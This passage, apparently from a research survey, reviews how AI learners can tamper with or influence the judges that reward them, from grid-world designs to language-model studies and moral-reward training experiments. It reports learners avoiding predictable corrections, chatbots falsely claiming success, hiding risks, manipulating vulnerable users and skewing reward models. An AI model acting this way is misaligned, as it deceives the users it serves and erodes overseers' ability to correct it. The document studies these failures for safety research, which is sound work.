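A small change to the career example shows how a learner can come to make that choice. Whichever parent the child asks, becoming a banker is worth 10 by the banker's standard and becoming a doctor is worth 1 by the doctor's. Asking the mother now subtracts 1 point by both standards. Asking her yields 9 by the banker's standard and 0 by the doctor's, while asking the father yields 10 and 1, so asking him is better by either standard. But the banker's standard applies if the child asks the mother, and the doctor's applies if the child asks the father. The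 child therefore compares 9 with 1 and asks the mother.

The equivalence between unriggable and uninfluenceable processes holds only for averages, so it offers limited reassurance. For the independent parents, the equivalent process uses artificial standards such as one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's. This is mathematically valid, but it isn't a way of finding out what the parents want.

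Armstrong and colleagues also trained Q-learners on a small grid, with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south and a parent on either side. They took the mother's answer as correct and compared an ordinary learner with one whose fixed standard was what the mother would say.

| Parents' answers | What the ordinary learner does | Reward by its own count | Reward by the mother's standard | Learner with the fixed standard |
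|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, although it knows her answer | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asks the father, who is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

The second row is the most worrying for moral feedback. As long as the learner asks nobody, it gives each standard half weight, so taking the money earns it 5, half of the full 10. An answer would only lower its reward, so it avoids asking for a judgment it can already predict.

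The other learner is an example of a counterfactual design, which Armstrong and colleagues illustrate with an envelope. A learner told to maximise whatever reward somebody will write in the envelope an hour from now can write its own. If it has to maximise what people would have written had they never turned it on, tampering with the envelope achieves nothing. Armstrong and colleagues prove that this construction makes any learning process uninfluenceable. But they concede that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking".

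### Removing the reason to tamper

Everitt and colleagues doubt that isolating or encrypting the reward process will keep working as learners become more capable. They look instead for designs in which tampering would not benefit the learner.

Their running example is a grid with rocks and diamonds. The user wants diamonds in a goal area, but the judge starts out rewarding rocks and penalising diamonds. If the learner passes the user, the user corrects the judge. The learner can also reach two switches that change the value of rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1.

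| Design | What the learner maximises | Best behaviour in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | The rewards it will receive | Sets both values to +1 and collects everything |
| Current standard, expecting changes | The future as today's judge would score it, allowing for the effect of later changes on its own behaviour | Avoids the user and the switches, and collects rocks |
| Current standard, ignoring changes | The same, but planned as if the judge would never change | Leaves the switches alone, doesn't avoid the user, and collects diamonds |
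| Direct learning | The standard the user intends, inferred from what the user does | Goes to the user, then collects diamonds |
| Counterfactual | The standard the user would have set if the learner had followed a fixed, safe policy | Predicts the correction and collects diamonds |

The two current-standard designs differ from the ordinary one in which of the judge's standards they use to score future states. If Sₜ is the state of the environment at step t and Θₜ is the judge's standard at that step, an ordinary learner maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ) over future steps, while a current-standard learner at step k maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ). If the standard is now B, a current-standard learner gains nothing by moving the judge to A, because it still scores future states by B.

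Judging future behaviour by today's standard removes the learner's reason to make the judge more lenient, but can give it a reason to protect the judge from change. If the learner expects a correction to change its later behaviour, the correction counts as a loss by today's standard, so the learner avoids the user. Everitt and colleagues prevent this by having the learner plan as if no change were coming. They cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning may naturally do this, while some variants of SARSA, a related algorithm, may plan for changes.

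The guarantees for the current-standard designs assume that the judge's standard does not affect the environment directly and that the judge's scores depend only on the state of the environment. The design that accounts for expected changes also requires that the standard carry no information about what will happen next. The first assumption fails if, for example, people treat a learner differently because they know how its judge scores it. The learner may then have a reason to change the judge to win their cooperation.

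In direct learning, the learner never observes the intended standard, so it cannot learn from experience how people's feedback relates to it. The designer has to specify this relationship, and if the specification is wrong, the learner may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. The counterfactual design avoids this problem but may ignore a genuine correction that people wouldn't have made under the safe policy. In both designs, the learner also has a reason to seek more information, which it could in principle do by forcibly interrogating the user.

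None of these designs prevents the learner from deceiving the judge's sensors. Everitt and colleagues consider two remedies. The judge could score the learner's entire history of actions and observations, and withhold reward from any history that includes tampering. But the version they prove possible rewards only one known good policy, which a designer could program directly. The judge could instead score the learner's beliefs about the world. If a car exploited the GPS bug, its internal model would still show that it had not arrived. But the judge must interpret those beliefs correctly, or the learner can game the interpretation instead.

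Their conclusions are about what a capable learner would have a reason to do, not what any trained system did. They tested no language models and assumed that the learner trains and acts in the same environment. They also left open how to specify a good standard.

### Feedback as evidence about a fixed standard

Assistance games are based on direct learning. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines one as a game between a human and a robot who receive the same reward. The reward depends on fixed parameters whose values only the human knows, although both players know how likely each possible value is. Sharing the reward gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn. The human in an assistance game also plans, whereas the companion in Cake or Death only answers questions.

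The learner treats feedback as evidence about the standard, so approval has no value of its own. Suppose it considers standards A and B equally likely and knows that a person has an 80% chance of approving its plan if A is right and a 30% chance if B is. Approval raises its belief in A to 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.15), or 73%, and disapproval lowers it to 22%. Approval happens 55% of the time, so the average belief after feedback is 0.55 × 73% + 0.45 × 22% = 50%, the same as before. The learner therefore cannot, on average, push its belief in a chosen direction by asking honest questions.

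Now suppose the learner flatters the person so much that they approve regardless of which standard is right. If the learner accounts for this, it learns nothing from the approval, and its belief in A stays at 50%. If its model of people leaves out the effect of flattery, its belief in A rises to 73% even when B is right. The learner's protection against this error depends on accurately modeling how people respond to it, which is difficult.

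Until recently, computation was another serious obstacle. *AssistanceZero* (2025) reports that the few earlier studies used small grids and about ten or fewer possible standards, while its own environment has around 10⁴⁰⁰. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) presents efficient algorithms for a repeated version of the game. It measures their performance by regret, the gap between the players' total reward and a set fraction of what the best joint policy would have received. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still assumes that both players know the initial probabilities, but no real user could write these down for moral standards.

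People can also mislead the learner. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) study robots that serve several people and maximise the sum of their payoffs. Suppose option X is worth 3 to Ann and 0 to Ben, and option Y is worth 2 to each. Y has the higher total, 4 to 3. But if Ann acts as if Y were worth nothing to her, the robot calculates a total of 3 for X and 2 for Y, and chooses X. Fickinger and colleagues examine how much the payoff people lose by acting against their own preferences discourages them from doing this.

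A deeper objection is that people's moral standards change, and a learner can help change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models this by letting the same event receive different scores under different standards. If a companion app gradually makes its user more tolerant of cruelty, the app's conduct is wrong by the user's earlier standard but acceptable by the later one. The paper compares eight ways to define alignment in such cases and finds that each may permit undesirable influence or be too risk-averse to be practical.

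This objection seems especially serious for moral feedback. A good argument can change somebody's moral standard just as flattery can, and most people would want to allow the argument. In an assistance game, we can treat the argument as helping people discover what they already valued, but only if we assume they already had a settled standard.

### Language models that influence their raters

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small language models on approval from simulated users. The learner was usually Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the same model simulated the users' feedback in all but one of the settings. The learner behaved well at first in almost every setting, but learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds of training.

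Two of the settings resemble forms of tampering. In one, users were unsure whether to do something harmful, and those who did it enjoyed it at first, which could improve their later ratings. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, so more users did it. This changes the source of the feedback, although Williams and colleagues call the setting unrealistic. In the other, the chatbot failed to book a ticket, but the user couldn't see the error. The chatbot learned to claim success, so the rating depended on false information.

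In simulated therapy, the chatbot gave harmful encouragement only to users whose descriptions suggested they would reward it, even when these users made up just 2% of the total. The other 98% got appropriate advice, so an average over all users would hardly reveal the problem.

When a second judge, GPT-4o-mini, removed conversations it rated harmful from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying but began to talk users out of booking. Mixing in safety data improved scores on standard safety tests but had little effect on the harm in therapy conversations, even when it made up three quarters of the training data.

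*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found a different result when the learner could not tell what users wanted. Some of the simulated users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The researchers varied the share of these users and tested the trained models on 1,000 Reddit posts in which people ask whether they were at fault. For every 10-percentage-point increase in that share, the models cleared 3 to 4 percentage points more of the people whom the Reddit community had blamed.

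The learner could still tell who was at fault about as well as before, but it endorsed everyone more readily. Asking for honesty hardly helped, as endorsement of at-fault posters rose by 11 points when they asked to be told if they were wrong and by 13 when they made no request. When users' wishes were visible during training, the learner mostly tailored its responses to those wishes instead, endorsing people who wanted validation at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault.

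The models playing the users were frozen in both studies. A learner changed what a user did or believed within a conversation, or adapted to what users already wanted, but nobody measured a lasting change in a person's moral standards.

*Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows how a learner can change the standard of a judge that is still in training. Reward models usually learn from comparisons between the learner's own answers, and a comparison records which answer is better but not why. The researchers trained a model so that its good answers tended to mention "AI" and its poor ones did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness.

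In 41% of the resulting comparisons, the preferred answer mentioned "AI" and the rejected one did not. The reverse happened in 0.12%. When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 ranked the one without "AI" higher 79% of the time, but the reward model trained on its rankings scored the one with "AI" higher 77% of the time. After reinforcement learning, the share of answers that mentioned "AI" rose from 19% to 100%.

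The learner did not need to intend to tamper or be aware of its training. The researchers also trained models with more worrying biases, including sexism, brand promotion and self-preservation. Each bias became more common when they sampled several answers and kept the one the reward model scored highest. But they deliberately built the link between bias and quality, and they say whether such a link arises in ordinary training is still an open question.

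Freezing an independent judge did not solve the problem. Four outside reward models all preferred answers without "AI" when the answers were otherwise similar, but they still selected more answers with "AI" because those answers were better. Repeated retraining on new comparisons had reduced the bias by the fifth round, but answer quality improved more slowly.

A learner that can address the judge directly may also influence it through persuasion. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) used reinforcement learning to make a 3-billion-parameter model better at persuading a particular Llama model. The trained model also got better at persuading Mistral and Qwen models it had not trained against, so replacing the judge might not stop a persuasive learner.

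### Correction and corruption

Freezing a judge prevents updates from corrupting it, but also from correcting it. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) measured how freezing a judge affected its accuracy, though not on moral questions. The researchers trained a model to propose research, using feedback from a second model that predicted how the proposals would turn out. When the second model stayed frozen, its accuracy in ranking pairs of proposals fell from 72% to 37%, worse than guessing. When the researchers recalibrated it against real experiments, its accuracy stayed at 61% or higher.

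The learner may be able to influence the people who give it moral corrections, whereas an experiment's result does not depend on how persuasive the proposal was.

Updating a judge improves it only if feedback corrects more errors than the learner's influence adds. Suppose a judge is wrong in 10% of cases, and each round of feedback corrects half of its errors. If the learner's influence adds errors in another 3% of cases per round, the error rate falls to 8%, then 7%, and levels off at 6%. If it adds 6%, the rate climbs towards 12%. The break-even point here is 5% per round. This comparison somewhat understates the case for updating, because a frozen judge's error rate also tends to rise as the learner finds its weak points.

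Designers can limit the learner's influence on the judge and still correct the judge by collecting feedback from people who never talk to the learner, on cases it did not choose. Everitt and colleagues mention feedback on hypothetical cases, sometimes called decoupled feedback. But a judge most needs correction on the new kinds of conduct the learner produces, and feedback on those is the easiest for the learner to skew. A reasonable compromise is to use the learner's conduct to find cases that need attention, then have people judge versions rewritten to remove the learner's arguments and style.

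Written standards make it somewhat easier to keep the learner from influencing its judge. Designers can switch Chaput's judges on and off without feedback from the learner, and a person can read a proposed change to a rule before it takes effect. Designers may still revise the rules for bad reasons if their information comes from the learner. In a combination of written and learned standards like the one Tennant and colleagues propose, people could review every change to the written part while the learned part adapts freely.

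To show that people can correct a judge without letting the learner influence it, researchers could start with a judge that has a known error, such as approving disclosures of private information if they come with an apology. They would retrain one copy on feedback about the learner's current behaviour, and a second on feedback about archived answers that cover the same situations but that the learner did not help write. People would also give both copies the same explicit correction about apologies.

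If the judge is open to correction, both copies should stop approving the apologetic disclosures, and learners trained with either copy should stop producing them. If the judge is closed to the learner, the copies should also agree on a large set of other cases. Equal approval rates would not establish this agreement, as the chess example shows, because two judges could each approve 300 of 1,000 cases and still disagree about 200. Retraining is partly random, so the researchers should compare the disagreement between these copies with the disagreement between two copies retrained on the same archive.

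They should also give the learner an action that delays or avoids the correction but slightly worsens its task performance. The design has failed if the learner chooses this action more often than one that worsens performance equally but has no other effect. They should also repeat the whole test with a judge that is easy to influence. If the learner leaves even that judge alone, it may lack the skill to tamper, and its good behaviour would reveal little about the design.

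## What the learner acquires from each kind of judge

Even if a judge is hard to exploit and closed to tampering, its designers may not know what the learner has learned from it. Suppose a clinic's assistant stops revealing patients' diagnoses to employers during training. It may have learned a habit that covers only requests like those, or a policy that transfers, so that it also refuses to tell a journalist which patients came in last week. It may have learned a manner of speaking, and write warmly about privacy without protecting it any better. Or it may have learned sound moral judgment, in which case it would still tell an emergency doctor about an unconscious patient's allergies.

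A learner can acquire several of these at once. A high reward is compatible with any of them, so each needs its own test.

| What the learner acquired | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| A habit | Change details with no moral importance, such as labels or the order of options | Its choices change |
| A policy that transfers | Give it a different kind of task | Its choices follow the same standard |
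| A manner of speaking | Compare what it writes with what it does | Its language becomes more moral but its conduct does not |
| Sound moral judgment | Give it cases with well-supported answers, including exceptions and one-sided accounts | It is right more often than before |

Tennant and colleagues found such a habit when they swapped the labels of the two moves in their game. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends testing reasoning models on several families of tasks, because a model trained on mathematics or code may still fail at legal analysis.

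Comparing a learner's words with its deeds is hard when its decision is also text. *Why2Speak* (2026) is not about morality, but its method could help. It compares the decision a model makes when its reasoning stops partway with the one it makes after finishing. If the two never differ, the later reasoning probably doesn't affect the decision. The paper also uses this check in a reward, which is 0 for a wrong decision, 1 for a right one, and 1.3 for a right one that depended on finishing the reasoning. In moral training, a learner could exploit this reward by starting with the wrong answer and then correcting itself to collect the extra 0.3.

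### A written rule and a language-model judge on the same task

The closest direct comparison of two kinds of judge comes from Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* Three language models played the iterated prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat, with one of three rewards:

- the payoff from the game
- the payoff plus half of a deontological action-level reward, based on the one Tennant and colleagues used
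- the payoff plus half of a reasoning-level reward from a frozen judge

The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the learner's justification from 0 to 4 based on whether the reasoning was sound, was consistent with deontology and supported the chosen move, and whether the learner seemed to be gaming the score.

Singh then tested the models on 30 short stories, each with four possible actions. In one, a poor family can't pay for a sick child's medicine while a wealthy customer waits. Every action has ratings from 0 to 1 for harm, deception, manipulation, selfishness and unfairness, and a model's score is the average rating of the actions it chooses, so lower is better. Each model went through the stories once normally and once with each of five adversarial prompts, which instructed it to adopt a persona that dismisses morality. The table shows how much these prompts worsened the scores on average.

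| Model | No training | Payoff only | Action-level rule | Reasoning-level judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, 27 billion parameters | 0.162 | 0.153 | 0.032 | 0.031 |
| Gemma-2, 9 billion | 0.180 | 0.134 | 0.046 | 0.061 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.046 | 0.071 | 0.043 | 0.027 |

On the 27-billion-parameter model, both moral rewards removed about four fifths of the decline, and the 95% intervals for the two morally trained versions do not overlap with those for the other two. The 9-billion-parameter results are in the same direction but less certain. On Llama, all the intervals overlap, so those results provide little evidence either way.

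The training game had only two moves and no story, so the largest model, at least, seems to have transferred more than a habit. But resisting a bad persona is a narrow achievement. Singh also gave the models 200 yes-or-no questions about everyday morality from ETHICS. The 27-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 78.0% to 66.5% with either moral reward, and Singh checked that the loss came from changed answers, not from answers the program couldn't read. Even under the adversarial prompts, where the trained versions should have had the advantage, they answered fewer ETHICS questions correctly than the untrained model every time.

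The model may have become worse at moral questions, even though it resisted immoral personas, because it learned to pick whichever option sounds kindest. That would work well in the stories but wouldn't help it decide whether an excuse or a claimed duty is reasonable, which is what half of these ETHICS questions test. The smaller models did not have this problem. Accuracy rose slightly on the 9-billion-parameter model, from 81.0% to 83.0% with the rule and 83.5% with the judge, and hardly changed on Llama.

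### Did the moral content of the reward matter?

Training can change a model even when the reward is random. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes work by Shao and colleagues in which random rewards substantially improved mathematical reasoning, apparently by activating abilities the model already had. A study of moral rewards therefore needs to compare them with random ones.

Singh ran this comparison on the 27-billion-parameter model, with 205 stories and five repetitions. A quarter of the training episodes now included an adversarial persona, except in one of the two random-reward runs.

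| Reward | Decline under adversarial prompts | ETHICS accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.175 | 78.0% |
| Random, with personas in training | 0.168 | 78.1% |
| Random, without personas | 0.177 | 78.0% |
| Action-level rule | 0.045 | 67.2% |
| Reasoning-level judge | 0.030 | 67.9% |

Like the judge's scores, the random rewards came after every answer and covered the same range, but they produced no improvement. So neither the training procedure nor practice with the personas explains the learner's improvement with the judge. This is good evidence that something in the judge's scores mattered.

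They are a poor match for the action-level rule, which almost never applied. The model cooperated in more than 95% of rounds before training, and only 10 of 3,040 attempts qualified for the moral reward. Yet those 10 rewards apparently changed the model nearly as much as scoring every answer did. Singh suggests that rare rewards can still push training in a consistent direction.

This result needs replication before anyone relies on it. The payoff-only run in the first experiment lacked just this rare reward and barely changed the model.

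The two morally trained models are also more alike than expected, given their different rewards. In the first experiment, their ETHICS accuracy differed by at most half a percentage point, with or without an adversarial prompt. An unnoticed feature of both runs may explain part of the effect. Training with a rare reward that has no moral content would help test this, as would using a judge that scores something other than morality, such as clarity. Singh acknowledges that the study lacks both comparisons and that the learner may have partly absorbed the judge's leanings.

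A further experiment suggests that much of what the model acquired was fairly simple. Singh calculated the average difference between the trained and untrained models' internal activity at one layer, then added it to the untrained model while it ran. This reduced the decline from 0.173 to 0.054, which is 83% of the improvement from training with the judge. A single adjustment can hardly contain a detailed moral standard, though it might make the model rely more on one it already has. The adjustment worked least well against a persona based on a well-known fictional character, which was also the prompt the trained models resisted least.

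Singh is the study's only author. One research group rated all the actions in the stories but did not measure how much its members agreed. Nobody compared the judge's scores with human moral judgments.

### Moral words and moral conduct

In Singh's comparison, the judge did worse than the written rule with the smallest model, which has 2 billion parameters. The decline under adversarial prompts was 0.057 with the judge and 0.037 with the rule. The judge had given nearly every justification the same score, with a standard deviation of 0.01 across training episodes, compared with 0.04 at 9 billion parameters and 0.05 at 27 billion.

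A learner can't learn much from a judge whose scores hardly vary. Suppose defecting earns 1 point more than cooperating, and the judge gives 0.57 to the justification for cooperating and 0.55 to the one for defecting. If the judge's score is given half weight, its preference for cooperating adds only 0.01 points, so defecting still earns more reward. The learner can still score 0.55 by giving a respectable justification for whatever it does. Singh describes the result as a gap between articulacy and commitment, in which a small model learns to say ethical things without doing them.

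Singh also argues that the gap closes as models grow and the judge's scores become more varied. This is plausible but rests on only three models. Llama fits the pattern poorly, because its scores varied less than those of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, yet the judge did better than the rule. The source of the judge's figure for the 2-billion-parameter model is also unclear, because Singh credits that model's figures to Tennant and colleagues, whose study of it used only written rewards.

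Varied scores don't guarantee good conduct, either. A learner might raise its scores by writing long answers, hedging carefully or naming ethical theories, without changing its choices. Singh cites work by Baker and colleagues in which training pressure on a model's reasoning led it to hide its reward hacking instead of stopping.

A written formula can reward moral vocabulary too. An and Du (2026), in *MoralReason*, trained separate copies of a 4-billion-parameter model to follow utilitarianism, deontology or virtue ethics in dilemmas with two options. Claude Sonnet 4 first worked out which option each theory would favour. After that, no judge was involved, and the reward was a fixed function:

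- +3 if the learner chooses the option that fits the theory
- −1 if it chooses the other option
- −3 if its decision is unclear
- +0.3 for each of the theory's keywords in its reasoning, up to a total of 2

An and Du set the limit on keywords so that using them can't make up for a bad choice. The right option without any keywords earns a reward of 3, while the wrong option with all of them earns 1. But if the learner chooses correctly, seven keywords raise its reward from 3 to 5, whether or not the reasoning around them makes sense. Although the formula is called a reasoning-level reward, it gives most of its weight to the action and the rest to keywords.

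The learners trained on 119 dilemmas that the theories disagreed about. An and Du then tested them on 50 others, with a prompt that named no theory.

| Target theory | Alignment score before training | Best score during training |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.207 | 0.964 |
| Deontology | 0.207 | 0.657 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.586 | 0.586 |

The utilitarian learner improved until the end of training. The deontological one peaked halfway through and then declined, and the virtue learner only got worse. An and Du suspect that the virtue learner had little to gain because the original model leaned towards virtue ethics.

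These scores may exaggerate the differences in the learner's behaviour. An and Du measure how often the learner's choices fit each theory, then apply a softmax function, which makes the three scores add up to 1 and can widen the differences between them. If the choices fitted the three theories at rates of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, the first theory's score would be 0.40 at a softmax temperature of 1 and 0.91 at a temperature of 0.1. A score of 0.964 therefore doesn't mean that the learner made the utilitarian choice 96.4% of the time. The table also shows the best result on the test dilemmas from any point in training, which favours the method.

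The utilitarian result shows transfer to new dilemmas, but these came from the same collection and had the same format. The first option fits deontology in 74.7% of the dilemmas and utilitarianism in only 58.5%, so when the two theories disagree, the utilitarian option is more often the second. If the options always appeared in the same order, some of the apparent transfer could come from the learner favouring the second option. Reversing the order would show whether it did.

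### A tournament of moral arguments

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) of Google DeepMind tested whether a model that learns to argue well about moral questions will also judge them well. They rewarded the learner for the quality of its arguments and used no formula or label to specify the right action.

1. A language model with 31 billion parameters extracted 185 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels, including *Les Misérables*, and translated each into logical statements.
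2. A logic solver checked that each of the two duties in a dilemma could be fulfilled alone but not together with the other. This left 156 dilemmas.
3. The learner, a version of Gemma 4 with about 4 billion parameters, wrote eight answers to each dilemma from the viewpoint of each of five ethical theories.
4. The same model then acted as judge and compared all 28 pairs of answers in both orders. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie.
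5. A program converted the wins and ties into a strength for each answer and subtracted a penalty if the answer was long compared with the other seven. Training then favoured answers that scored above the average of the others.

The researchers used the solver to remove dilemmas with an easy compromise. In the example they gave the extracting model, a man can feed a starving child only by stealing bread, so one duty requires the theft and the other forbids it. As written, the example would fail the check, because its premises already say that he stole the bread, which makes the duty not to steal impossible to fulfil. The check establishes that two duties conflict but can't determine which matters more, so the judge had to decide that.

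The fifth step uses a relative of the Bradley–Terry formula that allows for ties:

P(A beats B) = e^(strength of A) ÷ (e^(strength of A) + ν × e^(strength of B))

The number ν is greater than 1. With ν = 1.5 and two equally strong answers, each wins 40% of the time and they tie the other 20%.

Because the judge shared the learner's weights, it changed at every training step. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tested it before and after training on 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had rated. On pairs it could decide both times, its agreement with people barely changed, from 82.4% to 82.2%. But the share of all pairs it left unresolved rose from 33.5% to 47.3%, mostly because its preference depended more often on which argument came first.

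The learner's arguments became more forceful during training. On its second pass through the training data, its answers to the same dilemmas used "must" and "should" much more often than on the first, and "because" and "though" less often. Arguments with more words like "must" tended to win the tournament, so the learner had a clear incentive to use them. The style was similar under all five theories, and Kantian vocabulary declined even in answers that were supposed to be Kantian. This suggests that the learner had picked up a way of delivering verdicts rather than a particular moral doctrine.

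The table shows how the learner did on outside tests.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice is indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with the narrator, whoever that is | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The first row comes from ambiguous dilemmas, and the change is an improvement because a moral verdict shouldn't depend on the order of the options. The third row measures sycophancy. The model read the same conflict from each person's side and agreed with both people in nearly half the cases. Training did not clearly change this. The fall in fable accuracy is small, but its 95% interval, from 1.5 to 4.8 points, excludes zero.

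Order-dependence is a useful warning sign of poor judgment, but a model can judge badly without it. For example, a model that always blamed the older person in a dispute would give the same verdict whichever option came first. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a learner rewarded for reaching verdicts accepts whatever premise the user supplies, because that is the easiest way to reach one.

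The learner may not have needed training to become consistent. Putting four well-chosen examples in the untrained model's prompt reduced order-dependent verdicts to 2.1% and sycophancy to 26.8%. The drawback was that the model accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of cases.

Two variations on the training produced the same split between consistency and judgment. One replaced the dilemmas from novels with synthetic ones. The learner still acquired most of the forceful style, so the style came from the reward and not from Victor Hugo's writing. The other variation also trained the reasoning that the model writes before its answer, whereas the main run had directly trained only the visible answer. This recovered some of the lost fable accuracy but made the learner accept users' framing more often.

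The researchers trained each version only once, on one small model, and no person rated the learner's arguments. The outside tests rest on their own moral assumptions, such as that every fable has one correct moral. Most importantly for comparing judges, no run used a frozen judge, so the experiment can't separate the effect of rewarding arguments from the effect of letting the learner judge itself.

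### What the learner's own concepts allow

A reward scores how good one action was. The learner has to work out which other actions resemble it, and the judge can't directly control this. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) studied how much this matters.

People rated how ethical 50 actions were, from 0 to 100, and how similar the actions were to each other. The actions included stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper and paying for a cup of coffee. A simple learner then made 1,000 choices among 25 of the actions, with the human ratings as its reward, before choosing among the other 25 without feedback. It predicted each action's rating from the ratings of similar actions, using a similarity measure that was fixed in advance and came from one of 20 language models.

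Suppose stealing a quarter has a rating of 10 and paying for coffee has a rating of 80, and the learner has to predict the rating for refusing to pay a taxi driver. If it considers this 90% like stealing and 10% like buying coffee, a weighted average gives 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 80 = 17. If it sees the similarity as 30% and 70%, the prediction is 59, and it may well refuse to pay. The feedback was the same in both cases. (The ratings are invented and the calculation is simplified.)

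Learners whose idea of similarity was closer to people's chose better actions. The rank correlation was 0.36 during feedback and 0.63 on new actions. As a check, Wynn and colleagues built a learner that judged similarity by the length of an action's description. On new actions, about 438 of its 1,000 choices were rated below 50, compared with about 18 for a learner that used people's own similarity ratings.

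The study covers a small set of actions rated by English-speaking Americans, and its learners, unlike language models, could not revise their concepts. In Singh's experiment, moral rewards changed the model's internal representations considerably, while random rewards hardly changed them. Wynn and colleagues also tested nine chat models on their task. These models mostly avoided immoral actions from the start, and the correlation with human-like similarity shrank to 0.1. Current models are therefore unlikely to make crude mistakes such as confusing stealing with shopping, but subtler ones, such as treating silence as consent, could still limit what a judge can teach them.

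This gives another possible reason for the poor results at 2 billion parameters. A small model may learn less from the same feedback, however good the judge is. Comparisons between judges are fair only if the learner is the same.

### The form of the judge or the object of the reward

The differences between these studies may come from whether a written formula or a language model evaluates the learner. They may instead come from whether the learner is rewarded for its actions or its reasoning. The table sorts the rewards by both factors.

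| | Reward for actions | Reward for reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Written formula | The deontological rule in the prisoner's dilemma | Points for keywords, though only alongside a larger reward for actions |
| Language-model judge | Not tested in these studies | Claude's scores in the prisoner's dilemma; the tournament of arguments |

Singh compared the top left cell with the bottom right, so the two rewards differed in both factors. They also differed in frequency, since one arrived on every answer and the other on about one in 300. The two rewards produced nearly the same model, but with all these differences, that result can't be attributed to either factor. The artificial conscience in the Jiminy Cricket games belongs in the empty cell, but it trained a different kind of learner on a different task.

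On the evidence so far, what was rewarded looks like the better explanation. An and Du gave most of their reward for the action, and two of their three learners changed their choices. Singh's judge scored reasoning, but one of its criteria was whether the reasoning supported the move. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues rewarded only how well the learner argued, and it mainly learned to sound decisive. The pattern is suggestive at best, because the studies also differ in their learners, tasks and tests.

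The missing experiment would test all four conditions with the same learner and task. The prisoner's dilemma is a poor task for larger models because they cooperate anyway. Requests for private information would work better if the untrained learner often handles them badly.

- A formula for actions would check whether the learner disclosed anything without consent on file.
- A formula for reasoning would check whether the justification mentions each person affected and the state of their consent.
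- A language model judging actions would see the request, the records and what the learner did, but not its justification.
- A language model judging reasoning would see the request, the records and the justification, but not what the learner did.

All four rewards should arrive after every answer and have the same average and spread. Each also needs a control in which the researchers shuffle its rewards among the answers. Shuffling keeps the same numbers but breaks their connection with the learner's conduct, so this control matches the original reward more closely than random numbers from 0 to 4 would.

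After training, every learner would take the tests for habit, transfer, manner of speaking and judgment, and people who don't know which reward it received would assess its disclosures. If improper disclosures fell by 20 percentage points with either action-level reward and by 5 with either reasoning-level reward, the difference would be explained by whether the reward scores actions or reasoning. If they fell by 20 points with either language-model judge and by 5 with either formula, it would be explained by whether the judge is a language model or a formula. If only the language model that scores reasoning achieved the larger reduction, neither factor would explain it alone, and designers would have to choose the two together.
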